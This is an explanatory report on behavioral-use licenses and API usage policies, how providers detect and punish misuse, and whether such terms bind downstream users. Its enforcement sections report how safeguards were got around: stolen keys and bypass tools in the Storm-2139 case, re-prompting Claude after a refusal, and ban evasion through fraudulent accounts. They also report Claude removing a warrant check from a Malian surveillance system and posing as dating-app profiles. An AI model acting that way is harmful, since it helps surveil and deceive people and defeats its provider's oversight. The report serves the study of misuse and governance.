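# Behavioral-use licenses and API usage policies as tools against AI misuse

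## What are behavioral-use licenses and API usage policies?

Behavioral-use licenses and API usage policies are legal terms that list what people may not do with a developer's AI models. A developer that publishes a model for download can attach a behavioral-use license, which lets users run, copy and alter the model as long as they avoid the listed uses. A developer that keeps the model on its own computers and sells access sets a usage policy, which customers accept as part of the terms of service. The best-known behavioral-use licenses are the Responsible AI Licenses, or RAILs. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, rely on usage policies.

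Behavioral-use licenses and API usage policies both respond to the worry that a general tool can be used for good or harm. When the RAIL Initiative, a volunteer group, introduced the first of its RAIL licenses, it pointed out that software that speeds up cancer diagnosis can also run a surveillance system.

### Holding the weights and sending requests

A trained model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights. Anyone with the file can run the model on their own hardware, train it further on new examples to change its behavior, and share the result, all without contacting the developer. A model whose weights anyone can download is called an open-weight model, whatever its license.

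With a hosted model, the weights stay on the provider's machines. Users reach the model through an app or an API, an interface that lets one piece of software send requests to another. The provider's computers run the model for each request and return the answer, so the provider is involved in every use and can refuse further requests.

The same model can be available both as downloadable weights and through an API. If a start-up downloads an open-weight model and sells access to it through its own API, the start-up is the provider and its customers hold no weights. The original developer is only the licensor, the party that granted the license.

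### The RAIL licenses

Accounts of when RAIL began differ by a few months. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) dates the proposal to 2018, while the RAIL Initiative's own timeline dates the first prototype licenses to January 2019. A launch report by the technology news site VentureBeat explains the gap, saying that researchers from Google, Microsoft and IBM had spent most of the preceding year discussing the idea with a patent lawyer, Christopher Hines. Hines wrote the first two licenses, one for source code and one for finished software. He expected legal challenges because the project was trying to control behavior through intellectual property and contract law.

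Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2022) made the fuller argument in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*. Companies and governments had published dozens of ethical guidelines for AI, but nobody could enforce them. The team argued that a license lets a developer sue for breach of contract, infringement of intellectual property, or both. To show that this was feasible, they rewrote sentences from one such guideline, the Montreal Declaration, as license clauses. For example, a principle against imitating people to damage their reputation became a promise by the licensee not to do so.

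The team also drew clauses from the technical documentation of particular models. For example, the clause for a weather model trained only on data from the northeastern United States forbids using it to forecast weather anywhere else. RAIL licenses thus restrict both malicious use and honest use of a model that isn't good enough for the job. Both kinds of restriction need specific wording. An older software license for the JSON data format required that the software "be used for Good, not Evil", but, as Contractor and colleagues observed, most users can persuade themselves that they are not doing evil.

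In 2022 BigScience, an open research collaboration, released its language model BLOOM under a RAIL license, and RAIL licenses acquired a naming system. The RAIL Initiative's *From RAIL to Open RAIL* defines a RAIL as a license that restricts certain uses and requires the same restrictions on anything built from the licensed material. Letters after the name show what the restrictions cover: D for data, A for an application, M for a model, and S for source code. The prefix "Open" means that the material is free of charge and that users may relicense it on any terms that keep the restrictions. "ResearchRAIL" licenses allow research only. An OpenRAIL-M license therefore lets people use and redistribute a model for free, subject to a list of forbidden uses. It is not an open source license in the standard sense, because the Open Source Definition prohibits discrimination against fields of endeavor.

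The general-purpose OpenRAIL-M that BigScience (2022) published in August of that year has thirteen restrictions. Users may not:

- "impersonate or attempt to impersonate (e.g. deepfakes) others without their consent"
- publish generated content without a clear statement that a machine produced it
- let the model make fully automated decisions that harm someone's legal rights
- "provide medical advice and medical results interpretation"

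Weapons, malware and self-harm are not on the list. A general clause against breaking the law covers some of these uses, but only where they are already illegal. Later drafters filled part of the gap. The license generator that McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) put online in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* offers 25 clauses. Ten are compulsory, including a ban on weaponry and warfare.

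### Llama's license

Meta wrote its own terms for its open-weight Llama models instead of adopting a RAIL license. The *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) incorporates a separate acceptable use policy that users must follow. If a user breaches the agreement, Meta may terminate it, and the user must then stop using the model and delete it. Unlike OpenRAIL, the agreement also requires any company that had more than 700 million monthly users on the release date to request a separate license from Meta.

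Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* works as a behavioral-use license because it governs people who already have the weights, though its name suggests the rules of a hosted service. Its restrictions are broader than BigScience's and cover military uses, guns, illegal drugs, malware, the operation of critical infrastructure, fake reviews and the unlicensed practice of a profession.

### The OpenAI and Anthropic policies

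OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, group their prohibitions under five headings: protecting people, privacy, young people, people's ability to decide for themselves, and the training of other models. The first heading covers threats, weapons, cyberattacks, real-money gambling and attempts to get around OpenAI's safeguards. The privacy rules ban social scoring and real-time biometric identification in public places. The fourth heading covers fraud, political campaigning and high-stakes decisions made without human review, such as those on housing or credit. OpenAI can grant exceptions to named partners, and it requires advance approval for work for police, intelligence or national security bodies.

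Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has three tiers. The policy tracker ConductAtlas dates the current version to 12 November 2026. The first tier, the Universal Usage Standards, applies to everyone and groups its prohibitions under fifteen headings, including weapons, critical infrastructure, disinformation, surveillance and sexually explicit content. The second tier allows risky uses under certain conditions. If Claude makes a recommendation about a particular person in one of eleven areas, such as medicine, credit or employment, a qualified human must review it before anyone acts on it, and the person affected must be told that AI was involved. Machinery that could injure someone must have a human who can stop it and safety limits that do not depend on the model. The third tier adds rules for certain products. For example, a public-facing chatbot must disclose that it is an AI.

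The two companies forbid slightly different things. OpenAI bans all political campaigning, whereas Anthropic bans only deceptive campaigning. Anthropic also bans all erotic content, while OpenAI's list covers only sexual violence, non-consensual imagery and anything involving minors.

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) include the company's usage policy in the agreement that each user accepts, and OpenAI's *Business Terms* did the same for companies. Violating either policy therefore breaches the contract, and both companies reserve the right to cut off access.

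In 2023, Stanford researchers examined ten leading developers, all of which had published lists of prohibited uses. According to the Stanford Center for Research on Foundation Models' *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), only three disclosed how they enforced the rules, and only two gave users a reason when enforcing them. OpenAI now lets users appeal, and Anthropic names its sanctions, which range from a warning to termination.

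### How far the lists match

McDuff and colleagues set fifteen documents, the Claude and OpenAI policies among them, against their 25 clauses and concluded that most developers draw on the same short list. The differences show up in the wording. Three kinds of use illustrate them:

| Use | BigScience OpenRAIL-M | Meta, Llama 4 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | Ban without the person's consent | Ban without consent or legal right | Ban on using a likeness without consent where it could pass as authentic | Ban where it misleads; open parody allowed |
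| Medical advice | Outright ban | Ban on unlicensed practice | Ban on tools giving tailored advice without a licensed professional's involvement | Allowed with qualified review and disclosure |
| Weapons | No specific clause | Ban, including military use | Ban; national security work needs approval | Ban; some government contracts may adjust use limits |

In practice, the texts restrict impersonation in nearly the same way, but they differ on medical advice. A clinic whose doctors check every answer and tell patients about the AI could meet Anthropic's terms, and probably OpenAI's, but on a plain reading it would still breach OpenRAIL-M. On its *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* page, the RAIL Initiative suggests that someone in this position ask the licensor for permission. The newer generator has a softer clause that accepts medical oversight. Conditional rules are probably easier for a provider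 to apply, since it can ask customers for proof. Anthropic's terms for schools, for example, require the customer to help verify its identity and its use of the service.

The terms differ most on distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. OpenAI forbids it for models meant to replace its own, and Anthropic forbids it without permission. BigScience allows it but extends the use restrictions to the new model. Meta's Llama 3.2 agreement also allows it but requires anyone who distributes the resulting model to begin its name with "Llama". OpenAI says distillation can copy a model's abilities without its safeguards. That is a real concern, but a ban limited to intended replacements fits a commercial motive at least as well.

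### Changing the rules afterwards

A provider can change its usage policy for existing customers. OpenAI's changelog lists fourteen revisions since February 2021, including one in November 2022 that ended a requirement for developers to register their applications. OpenAI's *We're updating our Usage Policies* (2026) announced the latest revision and told customers that the old version would apply until 20 November, about a month later. Anthropic (2024) also reserved the right in its commercial terms to update its policy. A customer who dislikes the new rules can leave, but cannot stay on the old ones unless a separate agreement allows it.

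Licenses are much harder to change once granted. BigScience's copyright grant is "perpetual" and "irrevocable", subject to the license's conditions. The licensor reserves the right to update the model electronically and to restrict uses that violate the license, and users must make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. But nothing in the text lets the licensor add to the thirteen forbidden uses for people who already hold a copy. By contrast, OpenAI's services agreement gives business customers a right to use the service only "during the Term".

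It is less clear whether Meta can change the terms for existing Llama licensees. Meta did not make its grant expressly perpetual or irrevocable, and the agreement refers to a use policy on a web page that Meta could edit. But Meta did not reserve a right to amend the agreement, so a licensee could argue that the version in place at acceptance still governs. The visible changes to Meta's terms have come with new models. Compared with Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy*, the Llama 4 version adds a ban on removing safety measures and refers to US laws on biological and chemical weapons. A developer who still has Llama 3 can keep using it under the Llama 3 terms.

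### How common the licenses are

The best counts come from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. In 2025, McDuff and colleagues analyzed 1.7 million model repositories there, of which almost 650,000 had a license. They put RAIL licenses at 12.1% and open source licenses, which carry no use restrictions, at 61.5%. In their earlier study, from January 2024, the figure for RAIL licenses was 24.0%.

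The two percentages are comparable because both are shares of licensed repositories. The 2024 paper reports 41,700 out of 174,163 licensed repositories. An independent count confirms the base for 2025. The Critical Science Reading Group's *Responsible AI licenses (RAIL)* (2025) found 77,022 repositories under OpenRAIL licenses in June 2025, which is close to 12.1% of 650,000 (about 79,000) and far below 12.1% of 1.7 million (about 206,000).

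The number of RAIL repositories nearly doubled, but their share halved because the total number of licensed repositories grew almost fourfold. The 2025 paper's claim of growing adoption is therefore true only of the count. The 12.1% figure also seems to understate the share of behavioral-use licenses as a whole. The 2024 study counted Llama 2 separately, at 3,566 repositories, and the later figure is so close to the OpenRAIL tally that it probably includes few Llama models.

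Repository counts are a poor measure of how much use the licenses govern. Many of the RAIL repositories in 2024 held image generators because the popular Stable Diffusion model was released under an OpenRAIL license. RAIL ranked second by number of repositories but fourth by downloads, behind the Apache, MIT and Creative Commons licenses. Meta also used an Apache license for Muse Glimmer, the open-weight model it released in August 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026).

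## Who can detect misuse, and who can stop it?

Contractor and colleagues say that anyone who attaches conditions to a model must decide how to detect a breach, what consequences should follow, and how to enforce the terms. A company that hosts its own model can inspect requests, block them and close accounts, although determined users often regain access. The licensor of an open-weight model can write strict penalties into the license but usually won't find out when someone breaks it.

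### How breaches are detected

Every request to a hosted model passes through the provider's computers, so the provider can check it there. Microsoft described its own checks in detail when it sued a group that had broken into its Azure OpenAI Service, which sells access to OpenAI's models. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), they normally work like this:

1. Classifiers, which are models trained to sort content into categories, check the user's request for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and rate its severity from safe to high. Optional classifiers look for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.
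2. The service holds back the model's answer while the classifiers check that too. The user then receives either the answer or an error message.
3. A separate monitoring system looks for patterns across a customer's requests, such as how often harmful content turns up and how severe it is.

Human investigators handle the more serious cases. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the company's investigators review the activity, try to identify who is behind it and ban the accounts. Anthropic then uses the findings to improve its classifiers and policies.

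AI companies detect some misuse through outside tips. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers nine influence operations, which are covert attempts to sway public opinion. Anthropic found seven through its own detection and investigations. It found the other two, a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic and a campaign of fake grassroots posts in Kenya, after tips from researchers who track the Wagner mercenary group and from OpenAI, respectively. OpenAI's tip was about repeat offenders on its platform.

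A provider can see every request and still fail to detect misuse. One group in the September report ran a network of dating apps and used Claude to pose as the person behind roughly three out of four profiles. Claude sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The group's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single conversation revealed the deception or how the apps made money from it.

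The usage policies also forbid some uses that a classifier is unlikely to recognize. Microsoft, for example, bans decisions with serious consequences for people unless a human oversees them, but a request to rank job applicants looks the same whether or not a manager will check the ranking.

Models have answered even requests that their providers' own policies plainly forbid, as Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley found in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*. Anthropic admits to similar failures. Claude refused to write a report for a user linked to Chinese public security, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control". In a related case, Claude complied over many sessions without any safeguard stopping it.

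Monitoring reduces customers' privacy, because the provider has to process whatever they send. Microsoft therefore lets some customers with confidential or legally regulated data apply to have the abuse monitoring modified. They must meet extra criteria and attest to a specific use. This is sensible for a hospital, for example, but the provider then relies more on the customer's own account of its use.

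#### Open weights

The licensor of an open-weight model has no requests to inspect, because users run the model on their own hardware. Contractor and colleagues suggest that a licensor who expects trouble detecting breaches could require annual audits or regular reports of use. That could work for a few known business partners, but it seems unlikely to work for a model that strangers download thousands of times.

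McDuff and colleagues found tools for tracking adherence to behavioral-use licenses "severely lacking". Open source projects rely on automated code scanning, manual review and reports from the community. A scan can show that a product contains code under a RAIL license, but it is much less likely to show what people do with the product. McDuff and colleagues would like a public forum for complaints, similar to the one open source developers use. Contractor and colleagues had earlier proposed a community that would list violations publicly and find lawyers willing to work for free.

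Behavioral-use licenses and API usage policies both depend on someone noticing a breach. Some people who see a deepfake of a politician may complain. A landlord's use of a model to screen tenants is harder to notice, because the public doesn't see it and the rejected tenants may not know that a model was involved.

McDuff and colleagues also see promise in fingerprints and watermarks. A developer can fingerprint a model by training it to give a peculiar answer to a secret prompt, then later send that prompt to a suspicious service and see whether it gives the same answer. A watermark is a pattern in the model's outputs that people don't notice but a detector can find.

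Watermarks and fingerprints could show which model is behind a service or a piece of text, but not who used it or whether the use was forbidden. If a watermark linked a leaflet of medical advice to a model under OpenRAIL-M, the licensor would still have to find out who had generated it. To check for a fingerprint, the developer must query the suspected model, which isn't possible if the model runs privately. And if the software that generates the text adds the watermark, rather than the weights producing it, users can avoid it by running the model with different software.

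### What follows from a breach

Contractor and colleagues think a sensible license distinguishes between kinds of breach. For an accidental breach, a notice from the licensor may be enough. Other breaches, such as leaking the licensor's source code, are catastrophic, and the licensor should plan for them.

Providers of hosted models can carry out the range of responses their policies describe. They can block a single answer, warn the user, suspend the account or close it permanently. Bans are common. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026).

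Anthropic's total of over a million bans in six months includes users who broke its general terms of service or its rules on which countries it serves, so it isn't a count of dangerous people. When Anthropic studied accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity over the year to March 2026, it had enough detail to assess 832 of them thoroughly. The total also doesn't show how many bans were mistakes, and even a small error rate would mean thousands of wrongly banned users.

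A wrongful ban can do a lot of damage. In several of the September cases, Anthropic banned an entire organization along with the account that broke the rules. If a provider did that to an innocent start-up, the start-up's product could stop working for all its customers during the appeal. Appeals also work better when users know what they did wrong, but few developers told them in 2023.

The penalties in open-weight licenses are severe on paper. The sample license that Contractor and colleagues drafted lets the licensor, after a forbidden use:

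- disable the software through built-in or later-installed instructions
- take possession of all copies "wherever located, without demand or notice"
- require the user to return or destroy every copy, and to certify the destruction in writing
- publicize the violation on its website for a year, and notify everyone affected

Existing licenses are milder but share some of the same features. BigScience's OpenRAIL-M reserves the licensor's right to restrict forbidden uses "remotely or otherwise", and Meta's Llama 3.2 agreement requires licensees to delete the Llama materials after termination.

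A licensor has no practical way to carry out most of these threats. A developer can't remotely disable a file of weights. It could distribute the weights with software that checks in with a server and stops working on command, but anyone with the file could run it using other software. Meta can demand that a user delete Llama but can't see whether the user has done so. Termination does end the user's legal permission to copy or run the model, but how much that matters depends on whether a court would uphold the terms.

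### How providers enforce their terms

Contractor and colleagues correctly expected that cutting off API access would be easier than litigation, which is slow and expensive. Two cases from 2026 give some idea of how much cutting off access achieves.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts. The posts promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel that published a "sovereignty" index favorable to Russia. OpenAI traced the posts to a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that very likely originated in Russia. OpenAI doesn't offer its models there, but the operators used VPNs, which disguise a user's location.

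OpenAI banned the accounts, so the operators lost a tool for writing posts and designing logos. But they had not used OpenAI's models to write the institute's website. Of the 36 articles OpenAI checked there, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. Several linked Telegram channels, generally with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, were also beyond OpenAI's control. The operators could keep publishing on the website and the channels, using another company's model or a person to write their posts. Exposing the institute as a front may well have hurt them more than losing ChatGPT.

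The second case, from Anthropic's September report, is more worrying. A single subscriber, probably a consultant in Mali's capital, used Claude to build a surveillance system for the country's intelligence service. The system, Lakana 360, covers all three national mobile networks and about 25 million SIM cards. It can produce an intelligence dossier on any phone number, and Claude removed the step that required a warrant at the operator's request.

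Anthropic banned the consultant, which interrupted the design work. The ban did not affect the finished system, which runs on local computers with local models, presumably open-weight ones, since Claude is available only as a hosted service. Anthropic therefore could not cut off the intelligence service, which no longer needed Claude.

#### Coming back after a ban

Banned users can also open new accounts. One man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to mass-produce fake news. Anthropic accuses the Chinese company Alibaba of using nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities through distillation. When Anthropic banned that pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second one. To counter this, Anthropic tries to recognize returning users by their behavior.

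Some users respond to safeguards or bans by switching providers. Anthropic reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu gave up on extracting cyber skills from Claude Fable because the safeguards got in the way. It says Zhipu's staff switched to an older Claude model and to a competitor's model, which they judged less well protected. Earlier, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described a probably Russian influence operation that returned to ChatGPT, this time to write video prompts apparently meant for other models. One provider's ban is therefore more useful if other providers hear about it, and both companies say they share information with others in the industry.

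Nearly all of this evidence comes from the providers themselves, and they can report only the misuse they caught. Anthropic also says it chose its most notable cases rather than typical ones. The distillation cases call for extra caution because Anthropic is accusing commercial rivals. Other parts of the report have some outside support. Anthropic's account of one surveillance vendor closely matches what the journalism network Forbidden Stories published about the vendor in 2023. Anthropic's openness about its own failures also makes the report more credible. But nobody outside the companies can estimate from such reports what share of misuse goes undetected.

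### Stolen access and the Storm-2139 lawsuit

Account bans work badly against people who use someone else's account. Customers identify themselves to an API with a key, a secret string of characters, and whoever has the key can send requests at the customer's expense. Anthropic describes an activist who attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen keys. The activist switched between keys so that the requests blended in with the owners' own.

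Microsoft sued a group that had stolen keys to its Azure OpenAI Service. It discovered the unauthorized access in July 2024 and revoked it, according to the security news site teiss. The group, which Microsoft calls Storm-2139, had collected customer credentials exposed in public sources. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) explains that some members built tools to get around the safeguards, and others supplied the tools to users, often for a fee. The users then generated sexual images of celebrities, among other things.

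In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in federal court in Virginia. The court let the company seize a website the group depended on. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations.

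Microsoft based its case on four federal laws and two claims under Virginia law:

| Legal ground | What it covers, in brief |
|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Unauthorized access to computers |
| Digital Millennium Copyright Act | Getting around technical locks on copyrighted works |
| Lanham Act | Misuse of trademarks and misleading claims about a product's origin |
| Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act | Running a criminal enterprise |
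| Trespass to chattels (Virginia) | Interfering with someone else's property, such as servers |
| Tortious interference (Virginia) | Disrupting someone else's contracts |

Microsoft's complaint quotes the company's usage rules at length but does not allege breach of contract. The rules help to explain why the images were harmful, but the case is mainly about unauthorized access. Microsoft even sued three people for gaining access who, as far as it could tell, had not generated any forbidden content.

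A licensor of open weights could not use this strategy, because someone who downloads a model legitimately and then uses it for a forbidden purpose has not stolen a key or broken into anyone's computer. The licensor would have to rely on contract and copyright claims.

The seizure alarmed the group. Members blamed one another in emails to Microsoft's lawyers, and some posted the lawyers' personal details online. Microsoft took this as proof of a powerful deterrent effect. Any deterrence did not extend far beyond the group, since Anthropic was still describing a busy trade in stolen AI keys in September 2026.

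### Enforcement when the weights are public

Licensors who can't cut off a user's access must rely on the threat of a lawsuit. Contractor and colleagues think this threat has some force even if nobody sues. Large organizations have lawyers who check the license of any software before staff may use it, so many of them will avoid forbidden uses. The threat is weaker when the licensor is a volunteer and the violator is a large corporation, and weaker still when the violator is anonymous.

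Some companies sell access to open-weight models through their own APIs. These hosts can log requests, run classifiers and ban customers, as OpenAI does. The original developer can't do these things, and it can't see how customers use the model unless the host passes information on. A banned customer can move to another host or, with suitable hardware, download the weights and run the model themselves.

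An intermediary can also hide users from a developer that does monitor its service. Anthropic says that Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts. The customers thought that Kimi was answering.

Repositories such as Hugging Face don't see how people use a model after downloading it, but they can take the model down or restrict who may download it. This makes the model harder to find, which matters most in the first hours or days after its release. It has no effect on existing copies, and anyone who has one can upload it elsewhere under a new name. Fingerprints could help repositories detect these re-uploads, since a repository can run the models it stores and test them for a match.

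According to Microsoft, three of the four named defendants in the Storm-2139 case each had their own version of the same relay program. Removing the original would therefore not have disabled the others. Model weights are much larger files, but people copy them in the same way.

### Governments and the off switch

Providers don't have sole control over who can use their hosted models. In 2026 the US government restricted two of Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and lifted the restrictions at the end of June. A government can therefore temporarily restrict use that a provider's policy allows.

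The U.S. government has also pressed a developer to loosen its usage limits. Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused to drop them, the Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the label in court. Anthropic was able to keep its limits, but a customer as powerful as the Pentagon could penalize it for doing so.

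In both disputes, the government could pressure a single company. Once an open-weight model is on thousands of computers, no company can switch it off, even if a government orders it to.

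## Do the rules bind people further down the chain?

Many people who use an AI model did not get it from its developer. They download a modified copy from a stranger, or use an app whose maker pays for access to someone else's model. A behavioral-use license can bind these people only if everyone in between passes on its terms, and even then a court might not enforce it. A provider applies its usage policy to an app's users through the app's maker, whose access it can cut off. Neither the license nor the policy does much to restrict people who have only the model's outputs.

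### How a license gets lost

Suppose Ada releases an image generator under BigScience's OpenRAIL-M, which bans impersonating people without their consent. Ben fine-tunes it (trains it further on new examples) and publishes his version under the same license. Cleo uploads Ben's version to another site under the MIT license, which has no use restrictions. Dan downloads Cleo's copy and makes a deepfake of a local politician.

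| Person | What they accepted | What they did | Who could act against them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | Ada's license | Kept the restrictions | Nobody |
| Cleo | The license on Ben's version, if she agreed to it at all | Removed the restrictions | Ben, and perhaps Ada, could sue her or ask the site to take the upload down |
| Dan | The MIT license | Made the deepfake | Ada or Ben, but only if they own a copyright in the weights |

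Nobody can cut Dan off, because he has the file.

Ben followed the license's flow-down clause, which obliges users to impose the same restrictions on anyone they pass the model to. CompVis (2022), the research group that released Stable Diffusion, explains in its OpenRAIL license that modified versions may carry different terms as long as they keep at least the original use restrictions. Ben could therefore have added rules, but neither he nor Cleo could switch to the MIT license.

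The clause covers more than modified copies. According to BigScience's license, as listed in the public catalog ScanCode LicenseDB, "Derivatives of the Model" include any model made by transferring patterns from the original's weights or outputs so that it performs similarly. If Ben had trained a new, smaller model on pictures from Ada's model, the restrictions would still apply, even though the two models shared no weights. BigCode's *CodeML Open RAIL-M v0.1 License*, a version for code-writing models, defines distribution to include offering the model as a hosted service, so Cleo couldn't avoid that license's terms by putting the model behind a website instead of sharing the file.

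Even a broad definition binds only people who accepted the license. *Distillation and OSS Licensing*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, raises the point that someone who distills a model through an API, or from outputs found online, may never have seen the license.

Cleo's relabeling also removes the license's power to deter. Mitchell (2023) argues in *Open RAIL M Unclear* that a legal threat works on people who read a project's terms and know that someone could hold them to account. Even if Dan reads the terms, he will find only those of the MIT license.

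### Does anyone own the weights?

Ada has no contract with Dan, so she would need a copyright claim. Copyright binds even people who never agreed to anything, and open source software relies on this. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court held that the terms of an open source license can be conditions on the permission to copy, so a user who breaks them can be liable for copyright infringement. Under that rule, Cleo could not give Dan a permission she didn't have.

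The rule only helps if there is a copyright. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that model weights probably have none, for two reasons. First, the US Copyright Office protects only work whose expressive elements a human "actually formed". Developers choose the training data and method, but an automated process sets the weights. Henderson and Lemley compare this to prompting an image generator, which the Office likens to giving instructions to a commissioned artist. Second, US copyright excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are in effect a procedure for turning an input into an output.

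A reasonable objection is that courts protect object code, the ones and zeros a computer runs, even though people can't read it and its purpose is functional. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a translation of a program a person wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights.

They also consider what else a developer might own:

- **The training data.** Most developers don't own it, and collecting everything available online is not a creative selection. A developer who argued that its model contains copyrighted works would also be helping the authors who are suing AI companies for exactly that.
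- **The software that runs the model.** Copyright probably does protect this, but Dan can run the weights with other software.

Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce responsible-use terms. Meta did send copyright takedown requests to sites that hosted unofficial copies of Llama's weights, but it gave up as the copies multiplied and people began to contest the requests.

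Ada might struggle even if she did own a copyright. US courts distinguish conditions, which limit the permission to copy, from covenants, which are ordinary promises. Only breaking a condition can be infringement. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, also required that the broken term relate to one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or distribution. Cleo's upload fits that test fairly well because she distributed the model without permission, but a ban on deepfakes or medical advice fits badly because it concerns what people do with the model's output. Copyright may therefore support the flow-down clause better than it supports the restrictions that the clause passes on.

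The position in the EU seems similar. Henderson and Lemley cite a 2021 article by Begoña Gonzalez Otero that reaches much the same conclusion about models under EU copyright law. The EU also gives database makers a separate right, which the US lacks, but it isn't clear that a file of weights counts as a database.

### What a contract can do without copyright

If the weights have no copyright, the developer must rely on contract law, which binds only people who accepted the terms. US courts usually enforce "clickwrap" terms, which users must click to accept. The Ninth Circuit won't enforce "browsewrap" terms, which are merely posted somewhere on a site. Meta and Stability AI, the company behind later versions of Stable Diffusion, require a click before an official download, so someone in Ben's position has probably made a contract, but Dan hasn't. Courts have occasionally let restrictions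 on a particular object or piece of software bind later owners, but they dislike doing so. Henderson and Lemley doubt that a model includes any property that such restrictions could attach to.

#### Preemption

A developer that does have a contract may face another defense, copyright preemption. In the US, state law governs contracts, and federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that duplicate or conflict with it. The rationale is that a company shouldn't be able to use terms on a web page to restrict what Congress has left free to copy.

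Preemption comes in two forms. Express preemption comes from a section of the Copyright Act that overrides state-law rights equivalent to copyright. Courts usually ask whether the claim has an "extra element" that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim. Conflict preemption applies when enforcing a state-law claim would obstruct the purposes of copyright law, even if the claim isn't equivalent. Three cases show how far apart the courts are:

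- In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit enforced a license that came with a database and barred commercial use. It reasoned that a contract affects only the parties who made it and so isn't equivalent to copyright.
- In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), the Second Circuit rejected a claim that Google had broken the terms of a lyrics website by copying its transcriptions. The site didn't own the lyrics, and the court thought that its contract claim amounted to a right to control copying.
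- In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), Judge William Alsup, a federal trial judge in California, used conflict preemption to stop X from suing a company that had collected and sold its users' public posts. Alsup wrote that X was trying to entrench "its own private copyright system".

Many courts follow *ProCD*, under which copyright almost never overrides a contract. Henderson and Lemley list the Second, Sixth and perhaps Ninth Circuits as exceptions. The *Bright Data* decision could matter more than the rank of its court suggests, because *ProCD* did not discuss conflict preemption. The law professor Guy Rub welcomed the decision in *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For* (2024), calling it one of very few to apply conflict preemption to a contract. He noted that it avoided a line of Ninth Circuit cases that had rejected express preemption.

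#### Why a ban on deepfakes is safer than a ban on competitors

Henderson and Lemley expect bans on competing models to be the terms most vulnerable to preemption. A company that forbids customers to train a rival on its outputs is in nearly the same position as the lyrics website, because both claim control over the copying of material they don't own. Judges may also notice that AI companies defend their own training on other people's work as fair use. Antitrust law is another obstacle, because courts are more skeptical of a company that makes access conditional on not competing than of one that refuses access outright.

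Responsible-use terms have a better chance of surviving preemption because they mostly concern what the user is trying to do. A ban on impersonation protects privacy and people's control over their own likeness, and a ban on malware protects public safety. Henderson and Lemley imagine OpenAI suing a group for breach of contract after it posts ChatGPT's replies on social media as disinformation. The group copied text that OpenAI doesn't own, which favors preemption. But OpenAI could answer that it objects to the deception and the resulting harm to the company, not to the copying.

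Judge Alsup accepted that state privacy laws fall outside the scope of copyright, and Henderson and Lemley would treat responsible-use terms the same way unless the terms are a cover for commercial restrictions. But Henderson and Lemley warn that a court could extend the *Bright Data* reasoning to these terms, because a list of forbidden uses also gives a private company control over material it may not own.

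A more recent ruling favors companies that want to enforce their terms. Reddit sued Anthropic for collecting Reddit users' posts to train Claude, and Anthropic argued that the claims were really copyright claims. On 30 March 2026, Judge Trina Thompson, who sits in the same district as Alsup, disagreed and sent the case back to state court. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted* (2026), Thompson found that Reddit's ban on commercial scraping imposed obligations beyond copyright.

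If a ban on commercial scraping can survive preemption, a ban on deepfakes should too. But Thompson decided only that the claims could go ahead in state court, not that Reddit should win. Thompson also relied partly on allegations that Anthropic had bypassed technical safeguards, which someone who downloads public weights doesn't do.

Anthropic was arguing for a rule that would have weakened its own terms. Henderson and Lemley had foreseen this conflict of interest. Companies that depend on scraping may gain more from broad preemption than they lose, which gives them a reason not to test their own terms in court.

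Contract claims could also help open source licensors. *Data Scraping Opinion Implications for AI and Open Source Copyright Issues* (Meeker, 2024) describes a suit in which the Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit, asked a court to make the television maker Vizio release source code under an open source license. The nonprofit hadn't written the code and based its suit only on contract. Vizio tried and failed to move the case to federal court on preemption grounds. Meeker thought the *Bright Data* reasoning might give Vizio a basis for appeal.

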